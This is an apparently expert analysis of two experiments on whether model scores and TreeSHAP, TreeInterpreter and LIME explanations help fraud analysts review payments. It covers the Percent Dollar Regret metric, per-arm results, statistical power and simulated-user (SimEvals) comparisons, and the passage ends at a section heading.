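The researchers' main hypothesis was that analysts would make better decisions with the score and an explanation than with the score alone. An explanation might draw the analyst's attention to the relevant details of a payment and help her decide whether to follow or override the model. The researchers also expected the score to help, explanations to reduce escalations, the three explainers to differ in their effects, and real explanations to work better than made-up ones.

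The two placebo arms tested the last of these ideas. Six colored lines below the payment details might change how an analyst works regardless of what they say, for example by making her look at the order again. One placebo listed features picked at random, some of which could be useful by chance. The other listed details that have nothing to do with fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the buyer's IP address.

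The analysts again saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations. Among the five explanation arms, TreeSHAP came first and the two placebos came last. The analysts spent a fairly short time on each arm and, unlike at work, got no feedback on their decisions. The experiment therefore tested how well they used explanations that were fairly new to them. Analysts who had used the same display for months, and had learned when it was misleading, might do better.

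### From wrong decisions to lost revenue

Percent Dollar Regret (PDR) is the share of attainable revenue lost through wrong decisions, so lower is better. The calculation needs four numbers:

- λ = 3 is an honest customer's expected future spending, as a multiple of the current payment.
- β = 0.5 is the chance that a wrongly declined customer gives up on the purchase instead of paying another way.
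- δ = 0.1 is the chance that the retailer loses that customer's future spending too.
- α = 3 is the cost of approving a fraud, as a multiple of the payment. Besides the lost item and the surcharge, it allows for thieves returning to a shop that they have found to be lax, and for the penalties that card processors impose on shops with a lot of fraud.

For a payment of $100, these values give the following results.

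| Payment | Decision | Value to the retailer | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Approve | $400 | $0 |
| Legitimate | Decline | $320 | $80 |
| Fraudulent | Decline | $0 | $0 |
| Fraudulent | Approve | −$300 | $300 |

The $400 is the $100 sale plus $300 of future spending. If the analyst declines the honest customer, the retailer still has a 50% chance of making the sale, worth $50, and a 90% chance of keeping the future spending, worth $270. That comes to $320, or $80 less than before. In general, the shortfall on a declined legitimate payment of value v is (β + δλ)v, and the shortfall on an approved fraud is αv. Adding up the shortfalls and dividing by the best attainable revenue gives

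PDR = [ (β + δλ) × value of declined legitimate payments + α × value of approved frauds ] / [ (1 + λ) × value of all legitimate payments ]

With the chosen values, the three multipliers are 0.8, 3 and 4.

The paper lists α as −3, but α must be positive for the formula to work. With −3, every missed fraud would reduce the regret, so an analyst who approved fraudulent payments could score better than one who made no mistakes. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Practice*, a set of slides about the study, Amarasinghe (2022) writes the contribution of a missed fraud as −α times the payment. The intended size of α is therefore 3, and the paper probably includes the minus sign because a missed fraud is a loss.

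The invented analyst from earlier reviewed 100 payments, missed 9 of the 15 frauds and declined 17 of the 85 honest customers. If every payment was for $100, the missed frauds cost $2,700 and the declined customers $1,360, for a total of $4,060. Perfect decisions would have brought in 85 × $400 = $34,000, so the PDR is 4,060 / 34,000, or 11.9%.

Someone who approved all 100 payments without reviewing them would miss 15 frauds at $300 each, for a PDR of 13.2%. That is worse than the analyst's 11.9%, even though approving everything is more accurate than the analyst was. Declining everything would be worse than either, with a PDR of 20%. Because missing a fraud costs 3.75 times as much as declining a legitimate customer, declining saves money on average once the chance of fraud exceeds 80/380, or about 21%.

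PDR is based on revenue. Amarasinghe says in the slides that profit would have been better, but the team didn't have the data. A retailer that declines a legitimate $100 order loses only its margin on the goods, so PDR probably overstates the cost of declining legitimate orders relative to the cost of missing fraud. The formula also assumes that a customer's future spending grows in proportion to the current order, so it values the buyer of a $2,000 laptop 100 times as highly as the buyer of a $20 cable.

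Large payments also make the measure noisy. If one of the nine frauds that the invented analyst missed had been for $2,000 instead of $100, her PDR would have risen from 11.9% to 28.7%. An arm in the experiment contained only about 75 frauds, so a few large ones could noticeably change its result.

### Results in the seven arms

| Arm | PDR | Mean time | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Approved | Declined | Escalated |
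|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 30.7% | 71.7% | 22.4% | 5.9% |
| Score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 42.0% | 80.8% | 17.0% | 2.2% |
| TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 38.4% | 83.1% | 13.7% | 3.2% |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 37.0% | 81.7% | 15.5% | 2.8% |
| LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 43.3% | 85.2% | 12.2% | 2.6% |
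| Random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 42.0% | 85.5% | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| Irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 36.5% | 85.8% | 12.6% | 1.6% |

LIME's false positive rate of 8.0% doesn't fit the accuracy and precision in the same row, which imply a rate of about 8.9%.

The retailer was better off using its analysts than approving every payment, even though approving everything would score about 85% on accuracy, slightly higher than any arm. The PDR of approving everything would be about 13% if all payments were of equal value, and every arm had a lower PDR than that. The analysts' precision was also high enough to justify their decisions to decline payments. Between 31% and 43% of the payments they declined were fraudulent, well above the 21% at which declining starts to pay off.

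### Why the score raised accuracy but hardly changed PDR

With the score, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.03), almost entirely because the analysts declined fewer legitimate payments (12.0%, down from 18.7%). Recall stayed at about 49%. PDR went from 9.5% to 8.9%, a change that Amarasinghe and colleagues don't consider appreciable.

They attribute the mismatch to the costs. PDR depends mostly on missed frauds, and the analysts missed about as many with the score as without it. In a rough check using the published rates and treating all payments as equally valuable, missed frauds account for about two-thirds of the regret in the data-only arm. The drop in the false positive rate would lower PDR by only about 1.3 points, although it spares nearly six honest customers in every 100 payments.

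Counting every escalated payment as correct probably hides some of this gain. In the data-only arm, analysts escalated 5.9% of the payments, so more of their hardest cases counted as correct. With the score, they escalated only 2.2% and had to get more of the payments right themselves. PDR doesn't include a senior analyst's work, which appears only in the decision times.

Chance could also easily hide a difference of this size. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) recalculated the analysts' PDR and gave a 90% confidence interval of 6.8% to 11.2% for the score arm. The results are consistent with a true improvement of one or two points over the data-only arm, or with no improvement.

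### Where the saved seconds came from

The largest effect in the experiment was on decision time. Analysts took an average of 79.2 seconds per payment with the data alone and 51.3 seconds with the score (p = 0.0001). But these averages include more than the time analysts spent looking at the screen. The researchers list the 600-second penalty for escalations among the values they used to calculate mean decision time, and they say that fewer escalations contributed significantly to the faster decisions.

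If the reported means include the 600-second penalty for each escalated payment, then at an escalation rate of 5.9% the penalty accounts for 0.059 × 600 = 35.4 seconds of the mean time per payment.

| Arm | Reported mean time | Escalation penalty | Remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 s | 35.4 s | 43.8 s |
| Score | 51.3 s | 13.2 s | 38.1 s |
| TreeSHAP | 67.3 s | 19.2 s | 48.1 s |
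| TreeInterpreter | 65.6 s | 16.8 s | 48.8 s |
| LIME | 57.7 s | 15.6 s | 42.1 s |
| Random features | 56.3 s | 7.2 s | 49.1 s |
| Irrelevant features | 62.2 s | 9.6 s | 52.6 s |

On this calculation, about 22 of the 28 seconds saved by the score came from fewer escalations, and about 6 came from the analysts' own work. Escalations fell from about 30 to 11 out of 500, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). The saving matters to the retailer because senior analysts' time is expensive, but its size depends on the assumed 10 minutes per escalation. With 5 minutes, the score would save about 17 seconds per payment, and with 20 minutes it would save about 50.

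A lower escalation rate is good only if the analysts' greater confidence is justified. On the payments they decided with the score, their accuracy rose and their recall did not fall. This supports the researchers' view that the score made them more decisive, although by then they had also practiced on 500 payments.

### What the explanations added

Analysts took about 16 seconds longer per payment with TreeSHAP than with the score alone (p = 0.01), and about 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). They took about 6 seconds longer with LIME, but the researchers don't report this difference as significant. No explainer differed significantly from the score alone in PDR, accuracy, recall, false positive rate or escalation rate. Pooling the three explainers didn't change this, and none of the explainers differed significantly from the others.

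Analysts also escalated slightly more payments with each explainer than with the score alone, although they were expected to escalate fewer and reported being more confident. For TreeSHAP, the difference was about five payments out of 500, which could easily be due to chance but still accounts for 6 of the 16 extra seconds. Analysts spent the other 10 seconds or so on their own review, perhaps because they had six more lines to read and compare with the rest of the screen.

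Practice should have made the later arms faster, so it can't explain the slowdown. Unfamiliarity might explain part of it, particularly for TreeSHAP, the first explanation the analysts saw in this experiment.

With only three analysts, an arm could also look slow because one slow person happened to handle more of its payments. The researchers checked this with linear regressions that estimate the effect of an arm on decision time while allowing for who reviewed the payment and how much it was worth. The estimates hardly differed from the plain averages:

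- The score saved 27.9 seconds (p = 0.001).
- TreeSHAP added 15.9 seconds (p = 0.02).
- TreeInterpreter added 14.2 seconds (p = 0.03).

These regressions make it unlikely that the slowdown arose from which analyst happened to review which payments. They can't show that other analysts would slow down similarly, since three people are too few to estimate how much analysts vary. They also can't separate the effect of an arm from the effect of its place in the order. Amarasinghe and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they write that the regressions confirm that three analysts are enough for their conclusions. The small number of analysts matters less for this retailer, because these three were the only ones available to review its payments.

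LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest PDR of the seven arms. The high PDR may be partly due to chance in which payments the LIME arm received. Martin and colleagues calculated the PDR the fraud model would have had if it had decided the same payments alone.

| Arm | Analysts' PDR (90% interval) | Fraud model's PDR (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 9.2% (6.8–11.2) | 13.3% (8.2–17.2) |
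| TreeSHAP | 9.7% (7.8–11.6) | 10.9% (7.8–14.2) |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.0% (8.1–11.9) | 10.2% (7.5–12.1) |
| LIME | 11.6% (8.7–14.5) | 16.4% (9.9–22.6) |

The model was the same in all four rows, so its results differ only because the payments did. It did worst on the LIME payments, which suggests that they were the hardest to classify or the most expensive to get wrong. Compared with the model on the same payments, the analysts with LIME did best, with a PDR 4.8 points lower, and those with TreeInterpreter did worst, with almost no advantage. This comparison moves LIME from last place to first and leaves the other three arms in the same order. The intervals are far too wide to support either ranking, so LIME's 11.6% is not a good reason to drop it.

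The analysts' PDR for the score arm is 9.2% here and 8.9% in the original paper. Martin and colleagues suspect that the two teams excluded different warm-up payments or prepared the data differently. The 0.3-point gap matters little, but it is half the 0.6-point improvement the original paper shows for the score.

### How the placebos compared

Judging by PDR alone, a retailer would have had no reason to prefer any of the three explainers to a list of random features. The random list had a PDR of 9.0%, lower than all three explainers, and the irrelevant list had 9.7%, the same as TreeSHAP. Amarasinghe and colleagues report that the placebos performed similarly to the score and the real explanations on PDR and the accuracy measures.

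The placebos would have shown whether the content of the explanations was responsible for any benefit, but there was no benefit, so they are mostly useful for understanding the slowdown. The irrelevant list made the analysts about 11 seconds slower than the score alone (p = 0.08), so a list can slow analysts down even if it contains nothing worth studying.

Decision times were longer with TreeSHAP than with the random list (p = 0.08), and analysts escalated more payments with it (p = 0.03). The researchers suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they reached the placebos. This doesn't fit the decision times well, because analysts seem to have spent as long on payments with the random list as on those with a real explanation. Without the escalation penalty, the times were almost the same, 48 seconds with TreeSHAP and 49 with the random list, so the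 random list's whole advantage came from fewer escalations.

It is still unclear what the analysts were doing in that time. They rated the information in both placebo arms as much poorer than in the others, so they evidently noticed that something was wrong. In a drug trial, a placebo works as a control because patients can't tell it from the drug. Here, an analyst who noticed that a list was useless might ignore it, or might check the payment more carefully because she no longer trusts the display. A convincing but false list, with sensible features and invented contributions, would have been a stricter test of whether analysts use the content of an explanation.

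### Whether other costs would change the result

The researchers chose the cost values after analyzing the data and consulting the analysts at the end of the experiment. Choosing this late would have let them pick values that favored their results, so they recalculated PDR with other values and report that their findings were stable.

In the slides, Amarasinghe defines α more narrowly, as the cost of the item plus the surcharge, which would make it closer to 1 than to 3. This would hardly change the comparison between the score and the data alone, because the score saved money by reducing how often analysts declined honest customers' payments, and recall barely changed. A rough calculation that assumes equal payment values and ignores escalations puts the score's advantage at about 1.4 points whether α is 1 or 3.

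The value of the analysts' work is much more sensitive to α. With α = 1, approving every payment would give a PDR of about 4.4%, compared with 4.6% in the score arm and 6.0% in the data-only arm. Declining a payment would save money only if the chance of fraud was above 44%, and precision did not reach that level in any arm. The case for having people review these payments therefore depends on the long-term costs of fraud, which are the hardest part of α to estimate.

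The value of λ mainly affects how large PDR looks. A regret of 9% sounds small partly because the formula values an honest $100 sale at $400. If the formula left out future spending, the score arm's PDR would be about 33% for the same decisions, again assuming equal values.

### What the null result leaves open

Amarasinghe and colleagues used a significance level of 10%, as in the first experiment. At that level, with 500 payments per arm, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points in accuracy, according to a standard power calculation from the published results that treats each decision as independent. For PDR, the confidence intervals imply that the difference would have to be 4 or 5 points, about half of the score arm's regret. An explainer that cut losses from wrong decisions by a fifth would be valuable to a retailer, but this experiment would probably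 have missed the effect.

Effects on recall are even harder to measure because the experiment kept the actual fraud rate. This made the task realistic but left only about 75 frauds in each arm, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. Recall was 49.3% with the score alone and between 38.4% and 40.5% with the real explanations, a drop of about 10 points. The test for the three explainers together gives p = 0.13, and the 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 1. The explanations may have led analysts to catch many fewer frauds, but the drop could also be due to chance.

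The irrelevant list had the lowest recall of any arm, 29.9%. An ordinary test against the score arm gives a p-value of about 0.015, or about 0.08 after the Holm-Bonferroni correction for comparing five explanation arms with the score arm. The corrected value is still below the researchers' 10% threshold, so recall in the two arms is hard to call similar. But choosing recall after seeing the table makes a chance finding more likely than these p-values indicate.

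The order of the arms may also explain the results. The analysts approved 72% of payments with the data alone, 81% with the score, 82% to 85% with the real explanations and about 86% with the placebos. They may have become more lenient as the experiment went on, for reasons unrelated to the lists. Approving more payments means catching fewer frauds but declining fewer honest customers, and the false positive rate was lower in most of the later arms. Mixing the arms, so that an analyst saw a TreeSHAP list on one payment and only a score on the next, would have distinguished between the two explanations, though it would have been less like normal work.

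If the explanations did cause the drop in recall, they would make analysts miss about 1.5 more frauds for every 100 payments reviewed. If all payments had equal value, this would add 1.3 points to PDR, much less than the experiment could reliably detect.

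## Why the two experiments disagree about the model score

The model score lowered the analysts' accuracy by 11 percentage points in the first experiment and raised it by nearly 6 in the second. The analysts, the retailer, the fraud model and the review band were the same in both. The model's uncertainty within that band therefore can't explain the difference, although Jesus and colleagues suggested it as the reason for the drop in the first experiment.

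### How far the results conflict

Neither study found that explanations made analysts significantly more accurate than the score alone. On this main question, the two studies agree more than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest when they call their conclusion drastically different from the earlier one. Their published paper mistakenly calls the 2021 gain significant, but in their longer preprint they write only that the score made the analysts less accurate and that explanations restored much of the lost accuracy.

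Both experiments also found that analysts were slowest with the data alone. Only the second found that explanations slowed analysts down significantly compared with the score. The results directly contradict each other only on how the score affects accuracy.

### Putting both studies at the same fraud rate

About half of the payments in the first experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues say this difference is a likely reason the results conflict. Recall and the false positive rate are enough to check this explanation, because together they give the accuracy at any fraud rate.

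At 15% fraud, 100 payments in the data-only arm of 2021 would include 15 frauds. The analysts would decline 35.9% of the frauds, or 5.4, and approve 84.3% of the 85 legitimate payments, or 71.6. Their accuracy would be 77.0% instead of the reported 62.0%. The table shows this calculation for every arm, along with the 2024 results converted to an equal mix.

| Arm | 2021 at 50% fraud | 2024 at 50% fraud | 2021 at 15% fraud | 2024 at 15% fraud |
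|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 60.1% | 65.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Score | 52.7% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| LIME | 58.5% | 64.9% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| TreeInterpreter | 56.4% | 64.2% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| TreeSHAP | 59.5% | 63.9% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

The last column contains the published accuracies. For LIME in 2024, the conversion uses the 8.9% false positive rate implied by the rest of its row.

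The fraud rate explains part of the disagreement. The 2021 score arm is 7 points behind the data-only arm at 50% fraud and 5 points behind at 15% fraud. The 2021 explanation arms overtake the data-only arm at 15% fraud, as the explanation arms did in 2024. But the 2021 score arm is last at both rates, so the fraud rate alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

At 15% fraud, the two data-only arms are almost identical. The 2021 explanation arms are 2 to 3 points below their 2024 counterparts and rank in the same order. Only the score arms differ much, by 10 points. About six of those points come from the difference in false positive rates. The analysts declined 18 of the 92 legitimate payments in the 2021 score arm, and at the 2024 rate they would have declined 11, so much of the disagreement comes from seven payments.

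Explanations appeared to help in 2021 because the explanation arms were compared with the same score arm, which did so poorly. If that arm's result was a fluke, most of the apparent benefit was too.

The conversion assumes that analysts would catch the same share of frauds and refuse the same share of honest customers at any fraud rate. Under that assumption, if half the payments had been fraudulent, the 2024 explanation arms would have been 4 to 5 points less accurate than the score arm, because their lower recall would have had more effect on accuracy. The second experiment's conclusion might then have been that explanations do harm.

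The switch from accuracy to Percent Dollar Regret (PDR) can't explain the conflict, because the studies also disagree on accuracy. Applying the second experiment's costs to the 2021 decisions doesn't resolve it either. If 15% of payments were fraudulent and all payments had equal value, PDR would be 11.6% with the data alone, 13.8% with the score and between 11.5% and 12.4% with an explanation. Approving every payment without review would give 13.2%, slightly better than the analysts' result with the score.

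### What the analysts expected

Amarasinghe and colleagues also suggest that an unrealistic mix of payments could mislead the analysts. An analyst used to seeing fraud in about one in seven reviewed payments will hesitate to decline half the payments.

The decline rates support this. In 2021, the analysts declined 25% of payments with the data alone and 22% with the score. In 2024, they declined 22% and 17%, although fraud was less than a third as common. Nobody told the analysts which decisions were wrong, so in 2021 they had little chance to notice that the mix of payments had changed.

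The analysts' expectations about fraud explain why they missed most of the frauds in all five arms, but not why the score arm was the worst. An analyst who expects less fraud declines fewer payments, both fraudulent and legitimate, so her recall and her false positive rate should both fall. In the 2021 score arm, recall fell but the false positive rate rose. The analysts had become worse at telling fraudulent payments from legitimate ones, which a change in caution would not cause.

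### The option to escalate

Only the second experiment let analysts escalate payments. It counted escalated payments as correct, which favored the data-only arm, where analysts escalated more often. Without those payments, accuracy was about 75% with the data alone and 82% with the score, so the gain rises from 5.6 points to nearly 7. The score arm would still lead by more than 3 points even if its analysts had judged all their escalated payments incorrectly and the data-only analysts had judged all of theirs correctly.

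The rule doesn't explain the higher recall in 2024 either. In each arm, the analysts declined about 7 of the 15 frauds in every 100 payments. That is a recall of 46% to 48% before counting any escalated frauds, compared with 25% to 36% in 2021.

The option to escalate may still have changed how analysts handled the payments they decided themselves. Analysts who have to approve or decline every payment could guess carelessly, particularly when far more payments than usual look suspicious. But this could explain the conflict only if the forced choice harmed decisions more with the score than without it. The escalation rates suggest the opposite, because analysts with the score felt less need to escalate.

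### Practice from the first experiment

Before the second experiment began, the three analysts had made about 1,290 decisions in the first, nearly 1,100 of them with the score on the screen. They may have been learning how to use it. That would explain the poor result when the score first appeared, the better results in the 2021 explanation arms that followed, and the good result in the 2024 score arm. It would also explain why the data-only arms hardly differ at 15% fraud.

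Learning fits the pattern of results better than any other explanation, but it is unclear what the analysts would have learned. Jesus and colleagues describe them as already experienced with the fraud detection system before the first experiment. The analysts also received no feedback, so they couldn't find out when following the score had led to a wrong decision. A single arm that went badly for an unrelated reason would produce the same pattern.

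### How much could be chance

Chance seems unlikely to explain why the published accuracy fell in 2021 but rose in 2024. A rough test that treats every decision as independent gives p = 0.003 for the difference between the two changes. The evidence is much weaker when both experiments are compared at the same fraud rate, with the same test giving about p = 0.05 at 15% fraud and p = 0.07 at 50%.

The drop in the first experiment is also uncertain. At 15% fraud, it is 5 points, with a 90% confidence interval from a drop of 13 points to a gain of 3. The interval for the gain in the second experiment is about 1 to 10 points, so the two intervals overlap.

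If the score's true effect on recall and the false positive rate is the one measured in 2024, an experiment with the size and equal mix of the first would still show the score arm behind the data-only arm about one time in five. It would show a 7-point deficit only about one time in 200. Chance in the first experiment is therefore not enough to explain the disagreement if the second measured the effect exactly, but chance could also have favored the score arm in the second.

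The decisions in the 2021 score arm are strange in themselves. The analysts declined frauds only slightly more often than legitimate payments, and a gap at least that wide would appear about a third of the time if they had declined payments at random. With the data alone, the same analysts clearly distinguished frauds from legitimate payments (p = 0.001). A misleading score might have caused some wrong decisions, but the analysts still had all the payment data, and the same model's score did not worsen decisions that much in 2024. Chance or a temporary spell of poor performance seems more likely than a real effect of that size.

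A temporary drop in one analyst's performance would probably not be enough to explain the result. If the other two had stayed as accurate as in the data-only arm, the third would have had to be right on only about 38% of an equal mix, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Averaging the two effects at 15% fraud, with more weight on the more precise result, gives an accuracy gain of about 3 points from the score. The 90% interval runs from a loss of half a point to a gain of 7 points. If both experiments measured the same effect, this average is a fairer summary than either headline result. If the analysts were still learning to use the score in 2021, the second experiment is the better guide to their performance now.

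### Practice within each experiment

Both experiments added the score and the explanations in the same fixed order, so the order can't by itself explain why the results went in opposite directions, but it does affect how much to believe each one. If analysts improve with practice, part of the 2024 gain came from practice on the 500 payments they had just reviewed, and the 2021 drop understates the score's harm. If they tire, the 2024 gain understates the score's benefit, and part of the 2021 drop came from fatigue. In 2024, accuracy stayed between 81% and 83% in the score arm and the next five arms. Practice alone could produce this only if it stopped helping at about the moment the score appeared, which is possible, but a real benefit from the score is a simpler explanation.

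Jesus and colleagues started with the data alone so that the analysts could get used to each addition in turn. This order also keeps the model from influencing the data-only arm. An analyst who has read hundreds of explanations knows which details most affect the model's score, and she can't forget this when she returns to the plain data.

A second data-only block at the end would have kept this advantage and given some idea of how much the analysts had changed. Amarasinghe and colleagues did mix the random and irrelevant lists from the two placebo arms, so that the analysts wouldn't see a long run of useless explanations and change how they worked. The two placebos are therefore the only 2024 arms that can be compared without distortion from practice. Mixing TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME in the same way would have made the comparison between explainers much cleaner.

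### Three analysts and different payments

The researchers randomly assigned payments rather than analysts, so a naturally cautious or slow analyst affected every arm. But every analyst saw the score at some point, so the researchers had no comparison group that had never seen it.

Only three analysts were available, and Amarasinghe and colleagues add that these analysts could spare only a few hours a week from their regular work. One was much faster than the others, but that analyst's times followed the same pattern across the arms, and all three had similar PDR. The researchers therefore don't consider the small number of analysts a serious threat to their findings.

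They also checked accuracy with a logistic regression, which estimates how the score changes the odds of a correct decision while allowing for which analyst made it. The odds rose by a factor of 1.4 (p = 0.03). The raw percentages give the same factor, with the odds rising from about 3.3:1 to 4.6:1. So the 2024 gain didn't come from a better analyst handling more of the payments in the score arm. But the regression can't detect something that affected all three analysts during one stage, such as a busy week at work.

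Each arm also needed different payments, because an analyst who saw a payment twice might remember her earlier decision. Martin and colleagues checked that the payments in the 2024 arms followed roughly the same distribution. The confidence intervals above account for chance differences in how hard each arm's payments were, but not for differences in how the researchers stored or processed the results. Such a difference may explain the small discrepancy that Martin and colleagues found in the score arm's PDR, since that arm's data was stored in a separate database.

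### No feedback

In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts said the lack of feedback was an important difference from their usual work. At work, they receive periodic reviews of their overall performance and of particular payments they got wrong. Amarasinghe and colleagues explain that each arm of the experiment was too short for feedback.

Leaving out feedback has one advantage, because feedback during the experiment would have helped the analysts improve from stage to stage and made the problem of practice worse. To test whether analysts could learn to use explanations better, the researchers propose a training period for each arm and then a performance review, with only later decisions counting towards the results. In the first experiment, such a review would also have shown the analysts that half of the payments were fraudulent.

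### Where the fraud labels came from

All these results depend on knowing which payments were fraudulent. Jesus and colleagues write that they had fraud labels for the period but do not explain how the retailer established them. Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021) describe another Feedzai project on payment fraud in *Weakly Supervised Multi-Task Learning for Concept-Based Explainability*. They write that modern fraud-prevention systems store the outcome of each payment, and they treat these records as accurate.

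For an approved payment, that is mostly reasonable, because a cardholder who notices a fraudulent charge will usually dispute it. Some never notice, so a few frauds are probably labeled "legitimate", and an analyst's correct decision to decline one of them counts as a false positive. Since the payments went to the arms at random, such errors should make differences between the arms harder to detect without favoring any arm.

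Payments that a reviewer declined in 2019 are harder to label, because no charge went through for a cardholder to dispute. If the retailer used the reviewer's decision as the label, the experiments partly tested whether the analysts agreed with an earlier review. If that reviewer had also seen the score, analysts in the arms that displayed it would find it easier to agree, and the score would look more useful than it is. This could have inflated the 2024 gain, but it can't explain the 2021 drop, because the payments in both experiments came from the same set of historical records.

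## Testing with simulated analysts whether the explanations held useful information

The explanations may have failed to help because they held no useful information about fraud, or because the analysts couldn't use the information they held. A retailer should look for other explainers in the first case, and train its analysts or change the display in the second. Martin and colleagues tried to determine which was true with SimEvals, simulated user studies in which a machine-learning model replaces the analyst and receives the same information. They found no significant benefit from any explainer, but their comparison was too small to rule one out. Their published results also show that the analysts missed evidence of fraud that was on the screen.

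### How SimEvals work

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimEvals, a cheap way to choose which explanations to test on people. The researcher collects examples of what a participant would see and pairs each with the correct answer. She then trains a separate model on each kind of explanation and tests it on new examples. If one model does better than another, its kind of explanation contains more information about the answer, at least in a form the model can use.

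In one test, a simulated user and online workers predicted whether a pricing model would charge more for a piece of furniture if it were longer. After 1,000 training examples, the simulated user was right 99.7% of the time with LIME, 64.9% with SHAP and 60.3% with no explanation. The workers, 20 per condition, were right 69.4% of the time with LIME, 41.4% with SHAP and 48.6% with no explanation. Compared with no explanation, LIME raised accuracy by about 39 percentage points for the simulated user and about 21 for the workers.

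Chen and colleagues therefore warn that small differences between simulated users may not carry over to people. They recommend using SimEvals to narrow down the candidates before a user study, not to replace the study. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) repeats this advice. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, agrees and gives cognitive biases as one reason.

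The furniture task suits the method unusually well because the answer depends on a pricing model that the simulated user can't see, and an explanation is direct evidence about that model. A fraud analyst, however, has to answer a question about the buyer, and the explanation contains no new facts about the buyer.

### Setting up the simulation

Martin and colleagues trained random forests to predict whether a payment was fraudulent from its details, the model score and the contributions of the six listed features. For each explainer, they used 1,000 payments for training and validated on the 500 that the real analysts had reviewed with that explainer. They trained a fourth version without explanations and validated it on payments from the score arm.

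The researchers tried 12 settings and kept the one that did best on the validation payments, so the simulated results are probably slightly better than they would be on new payments.

A simulated analyst that receives the model score could ignore everything else and decline every payment scoring above some cut-off, which Martin and colleagues call parroting. To check for this, they compared each simulation's Percent Dollar Regret (PDR) with the fraud model's own PDR on the same payments. The simulations did better by about 3 to 6 points, which suggests that they used more than the score. However, a simulation that used only the score could also beat the fraud model by choosing a better cut-off. The comparison also can't show that the simulations used the explanations, since the simulation that received no explanation beat the fraud model too.

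### Results with and without explanations

| Information added to the payment and score | Simulation's PDR (90% interval) | Analysts' PDR (90% interval) | Fraud model's PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 7.1% (5.4–8.7) | 10.0% (8.1–11.9) | 10.2% |
| TreeSHAP | 8.1% (5.2–10.5) | 9.7% (7.8–11.6) | 10.9% |
| No explanation | 9.7% (4.7–12.7) | 9.2% (6.8–11.2) | 13.3% |
| LIME | 10.3% (6.1–13.1) | 11.6% (8.7–14.5) | 16.4% |

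All four simulation intervals overlap. Martin and colleagues conclude that the explainers did equally well and that none beat the version without an explanation, which matches the professional analysts' results.

Because the intervals overlap, it remains unclear whether some explanations were more informative than others, or whether any were useful. TreeInterpreter's PDR was 2.6 points lower than with no explanation, a saving of more than a quarter. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the true difference could be anywhere from 7 points lower to 2 points higher. The simulation had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 6.5 points, or two-thirds of the PDR with no explanation. The experiment with real analysts could also have missed a valuable effect, so it is unsurprising that neither found a significant one.

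The ranking is no more informative. Each row of the table comes from different payments, and the simulations' results rank in the same order as those of the fraud model, which used no explanations. TreeInterpreter may have come first only because its payments were easier.

Martin and colleagues used different payments in each row so that the simulations would match the analysts' arms. But a simulation can review the same payment twice without remembering it, so they could have tested each explainer's 500 payments both with and without the explanation. Any difference would then have come from the explanation, not the payments. They could also have used many more payments, since a simulation takes none of the analysts' time.

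### Frauds that the simulation caught and the analysts missed

For the three explainers, Martin and colleagues also report how often the simulated and real analysts made the same decision and how many payments in each combination were fraudulent. Adding these up gives 1,498 payments, 223 of them fraudulent.

| | Simulation | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 123 (55%) | 86 (39%) |
| Legitimate payments declined | 130 (10.2%) | 136 (10.7%) |

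The 86 frauds the analysts caught include the ones they escalated. The simulation caught 37 more while declining slightly fewer honest customers, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large (p < 0.001). It would have declined 145 payments that the analysts approved. Of those, 37% were fraudulent, well above the 21% at which declining starts to save money under the second experiment's costs.

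So the information on the screen could have supported better decisions than the analysts made. It is much less clear that the explanations supplied that information, because the simulation also had the payment details and the score. The simulation had a lower PDR than the analysts in all three explanation arms, but a slightly higher one without an explanation. This is what would happen if the explanations held information that the analysts couldn't use. But even for TreeInterpreter, where the contrast is largest, the contrast could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.3).

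The simulation also had an advantage unrelated to explanations, because it learned from 1,000 payments labelled with the correct answers, while the analysts got no feedback during the experiment. It also does not reproduce how the analysts think, since it predicted their individual decisions no better than the fraud model's score did.

### Removing the payment details

In a second test, Martin and colleagues took away the payment details and left only the score and the explanation.

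| Explainer | PDR with payment details | PDR without payment details |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 7.1% (5.4–8.7) | 7.2% (4.9–8.9) |
| TreeSHAP | 8.1% (5.2–10.5) | 9.7% (7.6–12.0) |
| LIME | 10.3% (6.1–13.1) | 15.2% (12.4–19.7) |

This test is cleaner than the first because each row compares the same payments. Removing the details made almost no difference with TreeInterpreter. The researchers report a significant loss for LIME and consider the loss for TreeSHAP small, although at 1.6 points it is a fifth of TreeSHAP's original regret. They suggest that analysts might work faster if they saw only the score and a TreeInterpreter or TreeSHAP explanation.

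That would be risky on this evidence. The simulation may have lost little because it had learned little from the details, since 1,000 payments with about 150 frauds are not much data for learning how 112 features relate to fraud. There was also no version with the score alone, which would have shown how much the explanation contributed. And an analyst might need the details to recognize a gift.

### Whether the lists matched what analysts look for

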